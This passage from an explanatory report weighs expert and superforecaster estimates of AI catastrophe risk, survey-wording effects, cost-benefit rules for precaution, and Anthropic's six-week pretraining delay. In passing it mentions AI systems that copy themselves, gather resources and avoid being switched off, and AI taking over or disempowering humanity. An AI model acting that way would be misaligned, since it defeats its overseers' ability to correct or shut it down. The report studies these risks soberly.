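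In this contest, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and did worse on AI. That is a problem for the argument that we should trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk because they have proven able to predict events and the experts are too close to their subject.

This doesn't mean we should trust the high numbers. The experts also gave the actual progress only about a one in four chance. And when the institute compared participants' accuracy so far with how worried they were about long-term risk, every correlation was close to zero. So few questions have resolved that luck affects the accuracy scores a good deal and could hide a modest link. Accuracy therefore doesn't yet help us choose between the risk forecasts, but it may once more questions resolve.

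Forecasting AI's capabilities is also a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if they were quite wrong about the pace of AI, correcting that mistake would raise their estimate to only a third of the experts' figure.

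### What 22 people disagreed about

After months of debate among 169 people had failed to resolve the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive discussion in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and published the outcome as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and many regard AI as one of the gravest dangers.

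The participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse (to fewer than a million people, for example) lasting at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, so these figures represent two ends of informed opinion and don't measure how many people are at each end.

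Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the sceptics and the worried participants. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours, the typical worried participant put in 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The two sides also differed little about anything that would be settled soon. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, the non-profit evaluator, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

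*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, explains why the effect is so small. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening, so the expected change in their estimate was small. The worried group would become less worried if nobody had found such abilities by 2030.

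The two sides disagreed mainly about the longer run. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

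For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a 50% fall in population or very low wellbeing, the two medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come. Many sceptics were uneasy about their low estimates, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

The disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

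The Forecasting Research Institute had found something similar in the tournament. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, as if each had a general sense of how fragile the world is. This is stronger evidence than the opinion polls that a broad outlook drives fear of AI. But low estimates also went together, which suggests that a broad outlook shapes the views of less worried participants just as much, and the pattern doesn't show which outlook is correct.

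### The estimates of 2026

The institute's panel of AI experts answered a new set of questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans in thinking and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

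Each row gives the risk if a particular scenario occurs. To get a single probability, a reader has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepts the median figures, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats everything else as slow would put the risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, it would be 6%. Quoting 10% as the overall risk assumes that rapid progress is certain.

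If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is about 30%. Worried and calm panellists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

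The other large exercise of 2026 seems far more alarming. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts distributed probability across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For the five years to late 2030, some of the average probabilities of a catastrophic outcome were:

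| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with precautions, every one of the 24 risks stayed at 5% or above.

The Delphi study's looser definition of "catastrophic" accounts for part of the contrast with the panel. Its figures also can't be combined as if the categories were independent, because they overlap heavily. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and cyberattacks, and under competition between developers if haste had led to it. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all the categories described the same disaster,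 its probability would be about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

The experts expected precautions to nearly halve the largest risks. This proportional reduction may be more useful to know than their estimates of the risks, because it can be right even if an expert overestimates the risk by the same factor with and without precautions. However, the study described the precautions only vaguely, so two experts who gave the same answer may have been imagining quite different policies.

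### Who answers

People who expect AI to be harmless rarely study its dangers for a living, so a panel of risk experts will contain too few of them. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

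Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions that mostly resolve within two years, where the right answer is usually that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone who habitually gives that answer will do well for a long time but will miss an important break in the trend when it comes.

There is also some doubt about how much the tournament's AI experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he had not noticed anybody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants. He also complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions. Other superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was probably hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

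In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%. The tournament's superforecasters answered 9% to a similar question. Alexander suspects that the Metaculus estimate was more than three times as high because the site attracts people who worry about such risks.

The 2026 panel is broader. It began with more than 300 experts, including economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and AI company staff, and their forecasts hardly differed by profession. This reduces the worry that one community's opinions dominate, although the experts still chose whether to join.

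### How the question shapes the answer

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. One randomly chosen group estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the median estimate was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

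Forecasts of AI's arrival are sensitive to how the question is worded. In the same survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption by employers could explain some of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it. Even with the definition held fixed, other changes in wording moved the dates by 10 to 15 years.

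The form of the answer may matter even more. When the question asked for odds, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million, enough to turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. People answering in percentages tend to choose a number between 1 and 99, and few think of writing 0.0001. The phrase "1 in ..." encourages people to write large numbers. Readers on an online forum noted that the examples shown with the question could also have caused the drop. Someone who has just read the odds of dying from lightning is already thinking about very rare events. One reader proposed repeating the experiment with matched examples in both formats.

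An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who already had opinions, and on superforecasters, who work with probabilities all the time. That is likely, but even if the format shifted the experts' answers by a factor of only ten, the shift would be larger than the entire gap between 3% and 0.38%. Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

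Readers have trouble with small probabilities too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends expressing risks as counts out of the same total, especially below 1%, where percentages need decimals. In that form, the tournament's two median forecasts for extinction caused by AI are about 4 in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000.

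A survey's answer categories can also affect its forecasts. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among several categories lean towards giving each an equal share. The Delphi study had five levels of harm, so an expert with no idea at all might put 20% in each, including "catastrophic". The highest average in the study was 21.5%. This may be a coincidence, and the experts plainly did distinguish between risks, but using five categories could have raised the smaller probabilities.

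Also, the Delphi figures are averages, whereas the panel's are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the average is 5.9%. Raising the highest estimate further would increase the average but leave the median unchanged.

Some forecasting questions are about people's future opinions of AI progress rather than the progress itself. In 2025, the institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The answers can be scored against the 2030 vote, even though "rapid" has no official definition. On average, panellists predicted that 23% would call progress rapid. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected.

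A panellist's own probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of colleagues she expects to say "rapid". Suppose she thinks that 85% of colleagues would say "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would say so even if it weren't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should answer 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If she instead answers 23%, that implies she gives rapid progress a chance of only about 5%. At least one panellist later said he had misread the question, so it is unclear whether the 23% is a probability of rapid progress or a forecast of colleagues' answers.

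Whether a forecast comes true also depends on its exact wording. The 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count, although many people would call it a restriction, because the forecast covered only initial releases and both models were already out.

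### Telling 1% from 3%

Suppose one forecaster gives each danger on a long list a 1% chance of happening, and another gives each a 3% chance. The dangers are unrelated, and one of the forecasters is exactly right. How many of the dangers would we have to follow to find out which?

After 100 cases, we would expect one disaster if the first forecaster is right and three if the second is. But luck would often produce two in either case, so 100 is too few. After 300 cases, the expected numbers are three and nine. We could agree in advance to believe the second forecaster if seven or more disasters happen and the first if fewer do. The binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of disasters, then tells us how often we would be wrong:

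| True chance per case | Expected disasters in 300 cases | Chance of seven or more | Chance that we believe the wrong forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 3% | 9 | 80% | 20% |

To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, we would need roughly 500 cases. Weather forecasters can collect that many in a couple of years, but a person who forecasts global catastrophes can't collect them at all. Forecasts of the same AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 don't count as separate cases, because they tend to be right or wrong together.

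Forecasts of extinction can be checked against at most one case. The experts' median forecast implies a 97% chance that humanity survives until 2100, and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%. Survival would therefore favor the superforecasters' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 1.03, and a historian in 2100 who began undecided between the two forecasts would be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'. Comparing their Brier scores would be no more decisive.

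Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated the chance of nuclear accidents, which are rare, by splitting them into steps, such as a burst pipe and then a failed pump, and finding out how often each step happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method is hard to apply to AI. The method requires a fairly complete list of the ways a system can fail, which nobody has for general-purpose AI. It also replaces one uncertain number with many, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates of these.

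Uncertainty about each step in a forecast compounds. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong in turn, its probability is about 3% if each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and about 1% if each has a 40% chance. Few people could say whether the chance that regulators fail to react in time, for instance, is closer to 40% or 50%. So the difference between 1% and 3% is within the margin of error of even the most careful reasoning about AI.

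Forecasts of smaller harms will be tested much sooner than forecasts of extinction. Experts who expect a major harm event by 2050 typically give even odds that it comes by 2035, so their 62% probability for 2050 implies about 31% for 2035. An event by 2035 would favor the experts' forecast over a forecast of 5% by a factor of about six, while the absence of one would favor the 5% forecast by a factor of only about 1.4. Either result would do little to settle the dispute about extinction.

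### Using a spread of forecasts

Some rules follow for anyone who has to use these numbers before more of them can be scored:

- Compare two forecasts only after checking that they have the same outcome, deadline and assumptions. Most of the apparent conflict between the Delphi study and the 2026 panel disappears, or becomes impossible to assess, at this step.
- Give people weight for the kind of question on which they have done well. The results so far support leaning towards experts on how fast AI will improve, and towards the median of a group over any one member. They support neither side on extinction.
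- Don't count each new survey as fresh evidence. Experts read the same papers, and some of them sit on several panels. If a fourth survey of similar people gives 5% again, we have learned more about their opinion than about AI.
- Decide what an average is supposed to mean before taking one. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, and it is the right figure for somebody who thinks that one of the two camps is correct and can't tell which. Somebody who thinks that both camps are reading the same evidence with random errors would do better to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 1.7%.
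- Treat a small probability as a range. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, 0.4% to 3% covers the medians of the tournament's two groups, but both medians could be wrong in the same direction.
- Try a decision at both ends of the range. If a precaution is worth its cost at 0.4% as well as at 3%, people can adopt it without first settling who is right. If it is worth its cost only at 3%, the disagreement matters, and research that might narrow it is worth paying for.

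## Setting how much precaution a risk justifies

The right precaution depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how much of the risk the precaution removes and what must be given up to take it. Knowing that a risk lies between 0.4% and 3% is therefore not enough to decide how worried to be. Hardly anybody carries an umbrella for a 1% chance of rain, but a 1% chance that a lift will fall is reason enough to close it.

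### The rule

If a harm has probability *p* and would cost *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, the average loss over many such cases. A precaution that removes a share *r* of the risk reduces that loss by *p* × *L* × *r*. It is worth its cost *C* when:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed the same rule for bodily defences such as vomiting and panic. A defence is worthwhile when it does less harm than the expected harm it prevents.

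The table applies the rule to a $100 billion event, using the illustrative probabilities of 24% and 60%, and to a global catastrophe with a probability of 1%. It values each of the 800 million lives lost in the catastrophe at $1 million, a tenth of the usual American figure.

| Harm | Probability | Loss | Share of risk removed | Precaution is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion event | 24% | $100 billion | 10% | $2.4 billion |
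| $100 billion event | 60% | $100 billion | 10% | $6 billion |
| Global catastrophe | 1% | $800 trillion | 10% | $800 billion |

The size of the harm changes the answer most. Going from the first kind of harm to the second multiplies the loss by 8,000, while raising the probability from 24% to 60% multiplies the result by only 2.5. Once people agree on which harm they mean, the share of the risk that a precaution removes usually matters most, because it is the least well known. If a precaution removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the figure in the first row falls to $240 million.

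### Why a good alarm is usually false

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of someone who hears a noise that could be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while failing to run from a real lion means losing 10,000. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At that threshold, 99% of escapes are false alarms.

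Over a thousand noises, each with a 2% chance of coming from a lion, running every time uses 100,000 calories, while staying put loses 200,000 because 20 of the noises are lions. Someone who always runs will be wrong 98% of the time and still be better off. For the same reason, people put up with smoke detectors that go off when they make toast, and a record of mostly false warnings about technology doesn't prove that people were too cautious.

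The principle has limits, and they matter for AI:

- The response has to be cheap. If running cost 5,000 calories, it would pay only when the chance of a lion was above 50%.
- The response has to work. If running prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.
- The costs add up. *The evolution of personality disorders* describes how an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with everything else an animal does and damages the body in the long run.

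Unlike most frightened animals, people can also respond to a risk by degrees. Schneier points out in *Fear and Overreaction* that most animal defences are all-or-nothing, so a bird either flies away or stays. A government can start with a light precaution, such as compulsory testing, and hold back more burdensome ones until the evidence is stronger. Better evidence also reduces false alarms without causing more missed dangers.

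### When people stop listening

A false alarm can also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested this in 2009 with American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. A tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio during the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

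Casualty figures don't show how people responded to the warnings. A 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although their impressions of how often alarms were false had little relation to the actual rate.

Tornado warnings come from one agency, which asks the same people to do the same thing each time. Warnings about AI come from many sources, which ask for different things, so the effect on trust may be weaker. Lost trust may also be harder to regain, because forecasters can show that warnings preceded most tornadoes, and nobody can yet show a similar record for AI catastrophes. Anyone who issues a dramatic warning about AI on thin evidence should therefore take into account the loss of trust in later warnings.

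### When caution kills

Fear of a technology can cause deaths if people replace it with something more dangerous. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, Germany quickly closed nearly half of its reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because power stations burned more coal, which polluted the air.

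The loss of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident raised electricity prices in Japan, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

Both figures come from models of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, so they are uncertain. But the rule shows how large the nuclear danger would have to be to justify the German closures on safety grounds. If a serious accident would eventually kill 10,000 people, the closures would save 1,100 lives a year only if they prevented an accident that had an 11% chance of happening each year. No Western reactor fleet has had serious accidents at close to that rate.

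### What a delay would cost

Delaying a useful technology also leads to deaths, but nobody can name the people it would have saved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In June and July 2026, the expert panel forecast some of AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these medians:

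| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

If AI progressed rapidly, the experts also expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. But they expected life satisfaction to hardly change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced.

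These forecasts compare slow and rapid progress rather than early and late starts, but they allow a rough estimate of how many deaths a delay would cause. Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives in its first year, 200,000 in its second and 300,000 in its third. With a one-year delay, it would save none, 100,000 and 200,000 in those years. The delay would cause 300,000 more deaths in total, which equals the number of lives AI would have saved in the third year without a delay. By the same logic, if AI caused the whole difference in deaths from the three diseases, a one-year delay would cause about 1.15 million more deaths by 2050. That estimate is probably too high, because many forecasters thought that poverty and weak health systems were greater obstacles than a lack of treatments.

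Counting only the three diseases, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by more than 0.14 percentage points (1.15 million lives divided by 800 million).

Delay is much harder to justify if AI lengthens lives. If the ten extra years built up evenly until 2100 and reached everyone in the world, the average person would lose about seven weeks of life from a year's delay. In a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the average person would lose about four years, assuming that the victims had 40 years left. To save more life than it lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than three percentage points, about a third of the 10% risk by 2100 that the median expert gives if progress is rapid. This estimate makes a generous assumption about AI's benefits, since the experts forecast the gain only for Americans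 and many doubted that even Americans would share it equally.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, proposed a much longer delay, holding back superintelligent AI until 2040. If that meant a ten-year delay, the same generous method gives a loss of about 16 months of life per person. To be worth it for the people alive today, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 3.4 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% could easily think it would, but someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% could not, because even removing the whole risk would lower the chance by only 0.38 points.

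### How much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled both how much to spend on making AI safer and how much risk to accept for its benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the first question. His main example assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, about ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part;
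- an average American life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of one person's consumption;
- future generations count for nothing.

In the model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

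The higher percentages seem to come from a mismatch of units. The model appears to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. By Jones's own calculation, removing all of the removable risk in the main example would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, more than twice as much. With both measured in years, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero, because the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

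That does not make safety spending a waste, because the result depends heavily on Jones's guess about how well the money works. The basic rule avoids the guess by asking how well it would *have* to work. Jones values a life lost ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs a tenth of a year's GDP. The spending is therefore worth it if it removes more than about 8% of the risk:

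| Chance of extinction within about ten years | Share of the risk that the spending must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.38% | 22% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 3% | 3% |

The top and bottom rows use the tournament's two median estimates of the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The risk over ten years should be lower, which would make the required share higher. The experts in the Delphi study thought that practical precautions could nearly halve the largest risks. Even if precautions achieved only half that reduction, spending 1% of GDP would look reasonable in all three rows. Valuing future generations would strengthen the case.

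### How much risk to accept

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), models what one-time extinction risk would be worth taking for an AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, while at 2 or more, wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much income grows.

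| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk: faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% at a coefficient of 2, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, since they directly offset the risk of death. But the last column assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far more than the panel expects. With the panel's forecasts (growth of 5% instead of 2%, and life expectancy of 95 years instead of 85), Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 9% at a coefficient of 2 and 7% at 3. Even these figures are too high, because the formula treats the gains as immediate when they would take decades.

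Other assumptions give much stricter limits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even an AI that raised growth to 30% a year would be worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it would also end everything that later generations might have had.

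These limits apply to a choice between taking a risk and giving up AI for good. As Jones acknowledges, people may also be able to wait until the risk is lower. A 4% risk might be acceptable under his model but still foolish to take if a year of work could reduce it to 2%.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Under this rule, even a minute probability of harm can justify any expense if the harm is large enough, which seems absurd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about an unarmed mugger who promises Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that its expected value still exceeds the value of his wallet, so he hands the wallet over.

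The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, and someone claims that a computer program has a one in a trillion chance of preventing them all from existing. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. At $1 million per life, removing the risk would be worth up to $10 billion, even though nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

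If we count only people alive today, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life, worth about $8,000, which largely solves the problem. Another reply is that a precaution could also cause a vast harm in some unforeseen way. If we can't tell from the evidence which of the two tiny probabilities is larger, they give no reason to act either way.

Neither reply justifies dismissing a risk of 1%. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that strike far fewer than one house in a hundred each year. But the estimates for AI share a weakness with the promise of Pascal's mugger if no evidence could lower them. Before spending a great deal on a small probability, it is reasonable to ask those who defend the estimate what evidence would make them reduce it.

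### Six weeks at Anthropic

In one real case, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

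In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project uses a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Because the wait applies to every new model, the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

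Nobody has published the cost of the six-week delay, but we can use the rule to work out how much risk the delay would have to remove to be justified. If it cost Anthropic and its customers $2 billion, it would have to remove 8% of the risk of a $100 billion event with a probability of 24%, or 3% if the probability were 60%. Those are large shares for a six-week delay at one company. For a global catastrophe with a probability of 1%, removing one part in 4,000 of the risk would be enough. The delay is therefore much easier to defend as a precaution against catastrophe than against a costly accident.

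Two or three days might not remove even that much, but gaining time was not the main aim. Better security could stop a criminal or a foreign government from stealing the model, and better alignment could make the model less reckless. The forecasters' estimate leaves out both effects, and outsiders can't yet measure either.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks. One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training other models and would have paused anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by delaying, but the delay also achieved little. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), so investors apparently did not expect heavy losses from the delay.

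Critics wanted much more precaution. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. The AI Futures Project wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A precaution that let a less careful developer take the lead could increase the risk. Both sides think the danger is serious, so more evidence of it would not settle the dispute, which depends on how rivals would respond.

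### Feeling, attention and policy

"Concern" can mean a feeling, the attention people give a problem, or the policies they support, and each can be excessive or inadequate independently of the others.

| Form of concern | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | Someone hears credible evidence of danger and feels no urge to find out more | Fear ruins someone's sleep or work without helping them do anything about the risk |
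| Attention | Nobody studies a risk even though the answer could change an expensive decision | One danger takes time and money from others where they would prevent more harm |
| Policy | A government rejects a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent | A government adopts one that costs more, including the lives lost through delay or worse substitutes |

Some anxiety is useful. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with unusually little anxiety die earlier than people with an average amount, partly because they have more accidents. But too much anxiety is also common, since about 15% of people have an anxiety disorder at some point in their lives. Even if the possible harm from AI were ten times as large, a person who can do little about it would gain nothing from being ten times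 as frightened.

Attention should usually come before expensive policy, because it costs less and can show whether the policy would work. Suppose a precaution costs $50 billion, and two equally likely estimates of the risk put its value at $80 billion and $10 billion. Without more information, the precaution's expected value is $45 billion, which is less than it costs, so a government should reject it. A study that revealed which estimate was right would let the government adopt the precaution only when it was worth having, for an average gain of $15 billion. Any study that cost less than that would be a good investment, even if it found the danger was small.

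The three forms can vary independently. An aircraft engineer may have no fear of flying, yet spend a career studying crashes and insist on grounding a plane with a cracked wing.

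## Recording, scoring and revising the judgement

Any level of concern people settle on in 2026 will need revising, and people are bad at remembering what they used to think. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, if the students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A written record prevents this mistake, whether or not the writer is worried about AI.

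### What to write down

1. Turn the worry into a question with a deadline, a threshold and a named source that will settle it.
2. Give a probability, starting from a base rate if there is one.
3. Name the evidence that would raise the probability and the evidence that would lower it, and say by how much.
4. Set review dates, and list the few events that would justify an extra review.
5. Score the forecasts when the question closes.
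6. Decide in advance which response each level of probability calls for, weighing its cost against the harm it would prevent.

A forecaster can check the third step with arithmetic. Suppose someone puts a danger at 20%, thinks a certain warning sign has a 30% chance of appearing this year, and would move to 40% if it did. A year without the sign must then lower the estimate to about 11.4%, because 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 11.4% = 20%. Someone who would move to 40% with the sign but stay at 20% without it should already be at 26%.

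A person with two or three worries can record them on one page. Each year, a newsroom could review the warnings it has printed, including the ones that came to nothing. A public body should publish its thresholds and let someone outside the responsible department decide how each question turned out.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set such triggers for reassessing their AI plans. One example is AI systems showing that they can complete several-week software projects on their own. Even this needs tighter wording, because it doesn't say how good the result must be or how often the system must succeed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that by March agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Two honest officials could disagree about whether that met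 the condition.

### A worry from start to finish

The town council in this example is invented, but the events are real. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The council opened its record on 5 July.

| Entry | What the council wrote |
|---|---|
| Worry | Criminals using AI will disrupt our services |
| Question | By 5 December 2026, will Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) say publicly that AI-assisted attacks on organisations have increased? |
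| Starting probability | 40% |
| Evidence that raises it | The NCSC says a rise is coming: multiply the odds by 6 |
| Evidence that lowers it | A month passes without a report: remove that month's share of the 40% |
| What doesn't count | Press stories without figures; break-ins by AI companies' own models during tests |
| Reviews | The fifth of each month |
| Response | At 30%, require two-step login and test the backups. At 60%, pay for overnight monitoring. Keep any measure until the question closes |

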